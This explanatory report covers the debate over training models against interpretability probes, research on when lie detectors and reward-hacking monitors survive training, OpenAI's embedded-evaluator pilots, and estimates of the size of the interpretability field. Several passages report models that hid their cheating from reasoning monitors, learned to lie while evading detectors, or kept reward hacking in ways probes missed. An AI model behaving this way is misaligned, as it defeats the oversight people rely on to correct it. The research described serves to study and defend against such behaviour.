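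The team also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The reward probes picked corrections about as well as they had on the original model's. This is the most relevant evidence, since training had directly pushed the model to score well on these probes, but it comes from a single run. The probes that detect false claims also kept working, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false, which is less surprising because the reward never depended on their readings.

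McGrath said the team never saw the reward signal fail. When they trained for too long, Gemma started writing nonsense first. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might eventually defeat the probes.

### The objection

Satya Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after McGrath's essay. Benson asked whether Goodfire was using "The Most Forbidden Technique", some AI safety writers' name for training a model against the tools used to inspect it. They expect such training to gradually ruin the tools. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

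In the best-known precedent, OpenAI penalized models when their written reasoning included plans to cheat. The models cheated less at first, but with more training they resumed cheating and no longer mentioned it, which made their reasoning less useful for detecting it.

Benson thought Goodfire's approach might be different because it divides the gradient into meaningful parts instead of punishing "bad thoughts". A commenter, JBlack, replied that this would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, and that otherwise training would push the unwanted behavior into the parts they don't understand. This concern largely applies today, since even good autoencoders leave some of a model's activity unexplained. Another commenter, khafra, compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

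Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that the idea was always bad. He thinks human compassion works somewhat like this, because people can feel rewarded just by believing a distant friend is happy, and they don't usually lose their compassion as they age. But he was talking about AIs that might be designed differently from language models, and he had no opinion on Goodfire.

Some critics objected to the business more than to the research. In the discussion of a later post by Neel Nanda, one argued that studying these methods differs from being paid to help the leading AI companies use them, and wanted to keep interpretability as a final check on those companies' models. Another worried that if a seller offered a method that appeared to stop cheating, developers might adopt it because nobody had yet shown that it also hid some of the cheating.

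### The replies

Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that safety researchers had worked on this for some time, including Nanda, people in Anthropic's fellowship program and the nonprofit FAR.AI. All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behavior. Developers already base such measures on a model's answers, and Nanda sees no principled reason to treat its activations differently. Whether training on activations is more dangerous depends on facts that researchers haven't established.

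Nanda also thinks a model's internals may show things its answers can't, such as whether it behaved well only because it recognized a test. A developer could then train the model to behave well for the right reasons. The check that critics want to protect may not be very useful yet. Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability to audit its models as experimental.

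Nanda's argument about robustness is close to McGrath's. Training tends to find the easiest way to increase the reward, so a probe must be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do that, but a less robust probe may be enough if behaving honestly is easier. Nanda was more worried about developers who regularly retrain a probe during training, because each new version puts more pressure on the model to become unreadable.

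Nanda doubted that leading developers would adopt these methods soon, because changing their training software would be difficult. A commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda partly conceded this for methods that only add a probe's score to the reward, which he now expected to be "fairly annoying" rather than "very annoying" to implement. His reason for doubting early adoption is therefore weaker for these methods, which are the kind Goodfire had tested.

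McGrath replied to the test-set problem. He suggested using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, during training and saving different, more compute-intensive ones for a final test. He was especially hopeful about AI agents that would investigate a finished model at length. He acknowledged that this may not work if the tools all rely on the same assumption, such as superposition, because the model could then become harder to interpret with any of them. Goodfire's later doubts about superposition complicate the choice of an independent tool.

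McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that, given current knowledge, nobody should use intentional design on a leading developer's main training run. He would first want researchers to plant problems in models and confirm that auditors could still find them as reliably as before. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a test set, and McGrath said he would not want to disrupt it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, would not recommend these methods for making a model less deceptive. Goodfire was concentrating on problems such as hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can check the results.

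In the essay, McGrath also denied that Goodfire was trying to build a self-improving superintelligence. He said the company wanted to interpret specialized scientific models and develop methods for aligning other people's models. These stated intentions do not rule out selling training methods to a leading developer once Goodfire considers the methods safe.

### When detectors survive

FAR.AI had already shown that the outcome can go either way. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They used a probe to help label the answers, and trained models on the labels. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies at random, the average value of lying is

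2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Honesty earns a higher average reward when p is above one third. But a detector's mistakes aren't random, and a model that learns which lies the detector misses can get a reward of 2 every time. Some models trained with reinforcement learning learned to avoid detection and lied in over 85% of their answers. Others became honest when the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. A method that learned from existing answers instead of trying out new ones kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

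The detector in this study read a frozen copy of the original model, as Goodfire's reward probes did, so using a frozen copy does not guarantee honesty. Goodfire's success fits the other conditions Cundy and Gleave identified, since its probes were accurate and it penalized drift.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested probes that read the model during training. They ran each experiment ten times on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. In a programming task, simply penalizing whatever a probe or a language-model judge flagged helped little, and most runs still ended in cheating. The detectors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. Artificial detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made random errors, did as well or better.

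Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them kept the probe's readings from drifting, although the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. More capable judges also remained more reliable during training. When the team applied these lessons to medical questions, both probes and judges reduced the model's agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses to about the level of a model never rewarded for it.

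Their third task is closest to Goodfire's. Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies and was rewarded for adding details, even invented ones. The best judge stopped this completely, but the best probe reduced it only slightly. The probe had caught 68% of the invented material in its own training data, but only about 30% of what appeared as the problem developed. This is a reason to doubt that probes will reduce hallucinations wherever developers try them, though it does not contradict Goodfire's result, because the model was smaller and the probe read the live model.

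Some evidence now contradicts Nanda's worry about retraining probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to give fewer harmful answers. A fixed probe soon stopped working as the model changed. When the researchers kept updating the probe or replaced it with a new one after every training step, a simple probe could still detect the harmful signal at the end of training. The best of the resulting models also resisted attempts to make them misbehave. The study tested only one model and one kind of harm, so it can't settle the question.

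A probe can lose accuracy even when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Researchers therefore need to compare against ordinary training before they attribute a probe's decline to training against it.

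These experiments support neither a general ban on using interpretability in training nor general confidence in it. Whether a detector keeps working when used in training depends on which model it reads, how it affects the reward, what mistakes it makes and how hard the alternative behavior is to learn. The experiments with detectors used only models with 12 billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the most capable models.

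### Where commercial and safety aims agree

Companies and safety researchers both benefit from tools that work on large models. In February 2026 Goodfire described adapting its software to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. It collected 3 billion activations overnight and could steer the model while it was reasoning. A small nonprofit would have found this work expensive, and a public description helps others do the same. Goodfire also pays for people to enter the field. It hired much of Apollo's former interpretability team and, according to its list of announcements, started a fellowship program in October 2025.

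A developer and a safety researcher would also want the same fix for Olmo, whose preference training had weakened its refusals. Ai2 notes that some of the harmful requests were framed as part of a story or a hypothetical.

A company that sells monitoring also has a commercial reason to keep probes working. Balsam pointed out that if Goodfire made models impossible to monitor, it would destroy part of its own business. But this incentive is limited, because a customer who buys a monitor for personal data needs that monitor to work and may not care whether training has damaged a lie detector that someone else would use.

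### Where they conflict

Secrecy is the clearest conflict. In his essay, McGrath reports ways of changing gradients that training had not got around, but he does not explain how they work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was holding back some results partly for commercial reasons. He added that it would be unwise to publish every step toward a method that might be dangerous, and admitted that he was being more guarded than he found comfortable as a scientist. He may be sincere about both reasons, but outsiders can't check whether the unpublished methods preserve detectors, which is what critics most want to know. The hallucination study is a partial exception, since Goodfire published its method in detail.

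The groups also chose different problems. Goodfire's deals start at more than $1 million, Balsam said, and its customers include life science and financial companies that have their own models or want to adapt open ones. For these customers, reducing invented facts is more urgent than knowing when a lie detector fails. Goodfire did check whether its probes still worked after training, but FAR.AI, and Wong with support from the MATS training program, studied the conditions that make detectors fail. This division of labor works as long as someone funds research into those failures. Balsam's reluctance to train against deception complicates the comparison, because Goodfire's critics would also want it to choose a safer commercial problem.

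The disagreement over likely customers remains unresolved. Nanda thought leading developers would make poor customers because there are only about five, and he doubted that any would pay more than $25 million for a method its own staff could reproduce. He suggested that Goodfire could earn more from companies that finetune open models. A critic still couldn't see how investors expected Goodfire to justify a valuation of more than $1.2 billion without helping to train the most capable models. OpenAI's later talks about buying Goodfire showed that a leading developer might pay far more for the whole company than for one method. However, Sam Altman's known interest was in Cammarata's work on neurons, not in training with probes.

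Methods that make training more precise may also make it faster. McGrath hopes models will learn from one example what now takes a hundred, so developers could get much more from the same computing budget. Other researchers have already used a similar technique to improve training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe on a frozen model, as Goodfire did, to reward another model for generating useful training tasks.

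Nanda is fairly relaxed about such uses. He guesses that training a model to write tidier code, for example, would damage lie detectors less than training it to appear safe. His argument addresses the worry about losing a test set, but not the worry that AI is advancing too quickly for safety research to keep up.

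## Access, payment and independence at AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Outside researchers usually study the internals of models with downloadable weights, such as Gemma and Qwen. The most capable models are closed, so outsiders need the developer's permission to examine their activations, and the developer can set conditions.

Some of this work requires more than a model's weights. Goodfire could trace Olmo's weakened refusals to particular training examples because Ai2 publishes the training data and several versions of the model. To repeat that on a closed model, Goodfire would need the developer's training data and checkpoints as well as the weights.

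Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for working inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. According to Apollo, the behavior behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo hoped to do embedded work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

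### From Altman's pledge to four pilots

After the attack, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. They wanted AI companies to redact reports only temporarily and only for specific reasons, such as security or intellectual property. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies and to keep their funding even if their findings are unflattering. Some of the signatories, including Transluce's two founders,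 lead groups that would do this work.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the right to request redactions.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the internals of the company's models.

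*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's assignment. Transluce has published its own terms in much more detail.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) |
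| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Access | Model internals, using Goodfire's platform; which models is unknown | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; their raw written reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents |
| Length | Unknown | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | Unknown | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
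| Rights to publish | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's right to redact them is unknown | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay out |

Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers. If Goodfire notices during training that a model is learning to deceive, they could change the training before the problem gets worse. But this arrangement resembles the service Goodfire sells to other customers more than an independent inspection, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

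Transluce's pilot is closer to an inspection but seems to involve much less interpretability. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models, but most of the access it lists is to text and documents. This fits Transluce's move from describing neurons to analyzing transcripts.

### Why critics say the access falls short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

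In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo may talk freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts its team.

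OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. In its announcement, OpenAI said access depends on what each assessment needs.

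Starting with a narrow pilot is reasonable if neither side has done this before. But the lack of standards explains only part of the gap, because the September letter had already proposed minimum conditions and OpenAI chose narrower ones. Altman's pledge was also about access, and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to decide what its own employees can see. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge. He welcomes the pilots and considers all four organizations good choices, but he fears the company is backing away from the pledge.

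Narrow access matters most when an assessor finds nothing wrong, because it can't rule out misbehavior in the parts of a model's development it didn't see. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

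### Who pays for Transluce

Transluce charges nothing for six weeks of work at OpenAI, so its other income has to cover the staff time. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations. Transluce received no revenue from the companies themselves.

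Transluce's policy rules out funding that would let donors control what it publishes, and Anthropic can't cancel its employees' donations as it could cancel a contract. But Transluce would lose 32% of its income without those donations, and many of the donors probably own Anthropic shares, which would lose value if the company got into trouble. The policy gives only the total donated, not the number of donors. One person who gave most of it would have far more influence than 50 people who each gave a little.

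The total may also understate how much Transluce depends on wealth from AI companies. The policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave. If an Anthropic researcher resigned in March and donated the proceeds of company shares in April, the gift would not count toward the 32%.

This income gives Transluce little reason to be lenient in the OpenAI pilot, because more than five times as much of it came from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, as from OpenAI employees. A skeptic might worry instead that Transluce would be too harsh on OpenAI, or too lenient with Anthropic if it evaluated Anthropic's models.

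The policy has several other safeguards:

- Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, cannot evaluate its models. This includes interests held through a spouse or dependent.
- When Transluce publishes findings about a model, it discloses any money from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.
- As an organization, Transluce owns no shares in AI developers.

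Transluce can accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this, but had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose potential conflicts for each evaluation. The developer whose system they evaluate must not control them organizationally or financially. METR has already used AEF-1 in a report, and Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, will use it to describe the conditions of its pilot.

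In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's twelve member organizations have too many ties to the AI industry through donors and staff. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared advisers make it less likely that one member would catch another's bias, though they do not alone show that anyone changed a finding.

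Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then looked for gaps in AEF-1. The checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or its direct competitors, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, but METR could still truthfully answer "no" to the checklist's question. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

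Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI listed Hewitt as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. The earlier work may have made Hewitt a better evaluator, but medical journals expect authors to disclose this kind of connection so that readers can judge for themselves.

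### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic itself invested in Goodfire's Series A, so its connection to Goodfire is more direct than its employees' connection to Transluce. If Anthropic still holds the shares, it owns part of an organization that is now examining the models of Anthropic's main competitor.

AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake but would not rule out the assignment. Its rule about control covers only control by the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could fully control the evaluator without breaking it. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panelist with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor usually has very little.

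It is unclear whether Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI. Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, but its Goodfire shares would gain value if OpenAI became a satisfied customer. Confidentiality may be a more practical concern, since Goodfire's researchers could learn how OpenAI trains its models.

Goodfire's commercial relationship with OpenAI probably matters more. OpenAI had recently considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale, which suggests that its leaders are not simply trying to please OpenAI. But OpenAI remains a possible buyer and a valuable customer, and Goodfire could lose both opportunities if a public report damaged OpenAI. If OpenAI is paying for the current work, Goodfire could also lose that fee.

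### Whether an embarrassing finding would become public

Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's internal tests fails to detect when a model lies. Transluce could publish that conclusion if it saw the failure in a released model. OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove the supporting test questions and transcripts, because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information in general. Transluce could then tell readers that the restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

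If the failure appeared only in an internal model, Transluce could not publish the result. This is a serious limit because Apollo argues for embedded work partly because of the danger from models that companies use before releasing them. The public might learn least from this pilot about those models, where embedded outsiders are most needed.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. That figure covers the whole board rather than the committee, but Transluce's last appeal is still to people within OpenAI's own structure.

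Apollo's terms are clearer about unfavorable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't request a removal simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The terms are weaker on conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

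Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Such an explanation keeps readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a clean result, but it can't replace the missing evidence. A reader who learns only that redactions weakened a conclusion may not know whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or proof of a serious fault.

Transluce refuses payment, so it has no fee to lose, but OpenAI still controls its future access. The two organizations intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and the terms Transluce has described do not guarantee a second assessment. A harsh report in January could therefore make the next agreement harder to reach, although Transluce says it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures AEF-1 can't address.

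These published terms protect Apollo's and Transluce's conclusions about released models reasonably well, their evidence less well, and what they learn about models that are never released very little. Goodfire has not published comparable terms. It may have equally good ones, but readers currently could not tell if OpenAI had removed something from Goodfire's findings.

### Funding and access that the host does not control

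Without outside assessors, the public depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to report. After OpenAI fired safety researchers in the fall of 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what people learn about their safety incidents. The pilots change this only partly, because OpenAI chose the assessors and decides how much access they get.

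Under some proposals, AI developers would not pay their own assessors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading developers pay into a common fund, though they would still supply the money collectively. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start the fund, so the fund's independence would depend on who decided how to spend the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to accredit and fund evaluators, partly because companies now choose their own.

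Neither kind of funding would give an interpretability researcher access to a closed model without the developer's consent, but a law could. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes draft European Union rules under which the Commission's right to evaluate models would include access to their weights, the systems that run them, and everything the developer's own employees can use. With that access, evaluators could use interpretability methods on closed models. The Commission's AI Office has also been seeking experts' views on embedded evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks.

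## How many people work on interpretability: estimates from 2022 to 2026

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the size of each. Those labeled as interpretability groups had a total of 122 full-time equivalents in September 2025. The true number could easily be twice that, and many more people spend part of their time on interpretability.

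### Why the count is difficult

Interpretability has no professional register. The closest equivalent is a directory that Neel Nanda announced in November 2025 on behalf of the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, a large AI conference, could add their names so that others could arrange to meet them. The directory would omit researchers who did not plan to attend or did not want to be contacted.

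People also disagree about what counts as interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that uses a neural network's internal states to help understand it, and said it took "an expansive view" of what might help. This includes probes and steering as well as circuits. Chris Olah's conditions for the 2021 grants were much stricter, and a count based on them would leave out many people the workshop would include. Both definitions exclude people who work on LIME and SHAP.

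Many researchers work on interpretability only part of the time. A professor might supervise one student who works on interpretability and four who don't, and an engineer at an AI developer might spend three months on a probe and then move to another project. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) would account for this, but it requires knowing how much time each person spends on interpretability, which employers rarely publish.

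### Counts of AI safety researchers

McAleese first estimated the size of the AI safety field in 2022, using staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and conversations with people at the organizations. The estimate was 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558), rounded to 300, and about 100 people doing non-technical work such as policy research. About 80 of the technical researchers were independent researchers, students and people in training programs who belonged to none of the listed organizations. McAleese found them through their posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. McAleese did not count interpretability researchers separately, so the 2022 estimate does not show how many there were.

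*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reclassified some of the organizations on McAleese's list and arrived at an average of 267 technical FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 110 to 552. It then took the geometric mean of this and two other estimates, which is less sensitive to one very high figure than an ordinary average is. Combining estimates does not help much if they all miss the same people.

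McAleese estimated that there were 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations in 2025, and about 500 non-technical FTEs. The figure for each organization was an "intuitive guess" based on its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. McAleese assigned each organization to a single category and classified ten as interpretability groups.

| Organization | FTEs, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
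| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Tegmark Group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

The total is 20% of all the technical FTEs on the list, but the list puts each organization in only one category, which distorts the total in both directions. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. All 15 people at Transluce count too, although it now mostly studies how models behave. Google DeepMind (30 FTEs) and OpenAI (15) are in other categories, so the total leaves out their interpretability researchers.

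University researchers are probably the largest omission. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard and Christopher Potts at Stanford received philanthropic grants for interpretability, but the list has no entry for their groups.

EleutherAI's estimated size depends heavily on whether one counts staff or full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese lists the institute under language model safety with 5 FTEs, while EleutherAI reports 15 staff. Both figures could be right, because many of its people work part-time or on other subjects.

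Readers of the 2025 analysis thought it missed a lot of people. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be too low, and said that counting staff who only sometimes work on safety could raise the total considerably.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 analysis implied more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the earlier one had implied fewer than 50. If each new list adds people who had already been in the field for years, the current list is probably missing people too. The reader estimated that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times the published one. McAleese replied that the new list covered more organizations, but that part of the rise came from a change in the method for estimating past years. Doubling the published total would therefore probably overcorrect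 for missing people.

### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted exponential curves to the data and found that the number of technical safety organizations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. If a field grows by a fraction r each year, the time it takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

For example, a field that grows by 24% a year doubles in about 3.2 years (0.693 ÷ 0.215). At 21%, it takes about 3.6 years.

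The 21% growth rate is probably too low because McAleese assumed, when estimating earlier years, that every organization had always been its current size. McAleese therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind for every year since the company began in 2010. This overstates the field's earlier size, which makes its growth look slower than it was.

Comparing the totals from 2022 and 2025 avoids that assumption, but the two totals cover different groups. An increase from 300 to 604 in three years is growth of 26% a year. But the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, and the 2025 list includes very few such people. Without those 80, the total rose from 197 to 604, or 45% a year. Some of that increase came from adding organizations that McAleese had missed in 2022, so 45% is probably too high. A model based on the 2022 data had predicted 484 FTEs for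 2025, about 20% fewer than McAleese counted.

None of these rates is specific to interpretability, which may have grown faster than AI safety as a whole. According to the 2025 analysis, six of the ten interpretability groups (Goodfire, Transluce, Tilde, Guide Labs, Decode Research and Simplex) started in 2024. They had 57 of the 82 FTEs outside Anthropic. Some of their staff had moved from older groups, as Apollo's researchers did, so not all of these jobs brought new people into the field.

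### Papers and conference attendance

The figures for 2026 mostly count papers and places in training programs. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) gives submission counts for all three editions of the workshop, two of which were at ICML, a large AI conference.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
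| Papers submitted | 143 | 320 | 801 |

Submissions therefore grew 5.6-fold in two years, or 137% a year. At 24% a year, the number of researchers would have grown only 1.5-fold over the same period. Some of the difference could come from researchers who moved into interpretability from other subjects or had not heard of the first workshop. Individuals also submitted more papers. The share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one rose from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, when one person was first author of six.

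Single-author papers rose from about 13 (9% of submissions) to 192 (24%), which accounts for 27% of the total increase. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools, which can now run experiments and write up the results, probably contributed a good deal to the growth in submissions, but they did not try to separate this effect from growth in the number of researchers. A commenter reported that single-author papers at the journal TMLR increased 13-fold in a year. TMLR now limits most people to two such papers a year.

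The workshop's organizers ran every paper through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Papers by single authors and by people with several first-author papers had more flagged text than average. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Pangram measures only style, so a paper could get a high score even if a researcher did all the experiments and then had an AI model improve the English.

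NeurIPS (2026) found a similar problem in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram rated 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) as entirely AI-generated, but had flagged only 1% of accepted papers at ICLR 2026, another AI conference. The difference suggests that accepted papers are a better guide than submissions to the number of active researchers, although position papers may also be easier to generate than experimental ones.

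The number of accepted papers is also an imperfect measure of the field's size, because it depends partly on the organizers' decisions. The 2026 workshop had room for only about 200 posters, so its organizers also accepted good papers as virtual posters. AI-generated reviews may affect the number too. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers, Arditi and colleagues could compare reviews that appeared to be written by AI with those that appeared to be written by people. The apparent AI reviews scored the papers 1.38 points higher on average.

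Attendance is harder to inflate with AI. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that more than 600 people came to the 2025 workshop. But the audience probably included curious people from other fields, and many interpretability researchers did not attend the conference.

### Training places and job advertisements

Research fellowships in AI safety were on course to have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. The programs are short, so this figure can't be compared directly with the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list, which is less than a third as large. If each place were full-time for three months, 2,000 places would equal 500 FTEs over a year. If a fifth of participants worked on interpretability, the same share as on McAleese's list, they would add about 100 FTEs.

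Not all graduates of training programs find research jobs. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the best-known programs, and others may have less success. Organizations also lack experienced researchers to supervise new ones, so training more people does not increase the number of permanent researchers by the same amount.

Job advertisements are another possible source. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to recognize AI development jobs in US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, and found about 1.6 million. CSET used a separate dataset of employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. This approach works for a large occupation with recognizable job titles, but an interpretability researcher may be called a "research scientist", and students and fellows often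 have no job title at all. In a field of a few hundred people, a small number of classification errors could greatly change the result.

### Estimating the people missing from lists

Researchers who can't count a whole population sometimes estimate it from two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

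Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 120 people wrote papers for an interpretability workshop and 80 people appear on the staff pages of interpretability organizations, with 40 names on both lists. Half of the staff are also workshop authors. If the workshop attracted the same proportion of everyone else in the field, its 120 authors are half of the field:

total = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240 people

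The lists contain 160 different names (120 + 80 − 40), so the estimate implies that another 80 people are on neither.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is probably false in interpretability, because people with research jobs have more time and more reason to write papers. Suppose the field has 400 people. The 120 authors would then be 30% of it, and independent lists would share 24 names (30% of the 80 staff). If the lists share 40 names because staff are especially likely to submit papers, the formula still gives 240, which is 160 too low.

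The estimate can also be too high. If several companies stopped their staff from publishing, the lists might share only 20 names, and the estimate would rise to 480. Failing to match two spellings of one person's name also raises the estimate. Even with perfect lists, the result is a number of people, not FTEs.

### A range for late 2026

The narrow estimate below includes only people whose main paid work is interpretability, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). It starts from the 122 FTEs in the 2025 analysis and projects that number forward 15 months to December 2026. The shares for individual organizations are guesses.

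| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability groups in September 2025 | 122 | 122 |
| Correct for the single categories | Remove half of Anthropic and Transluce: 94.5 | Add half of Google DeepMind, a third of OpenAI and all of EleutherAI: 147 |
| Correct for people missing from the list | No change: 94.5 | Double: 294 |
| Add 15 months of growth at 21% a year | About 120 | About 370 |

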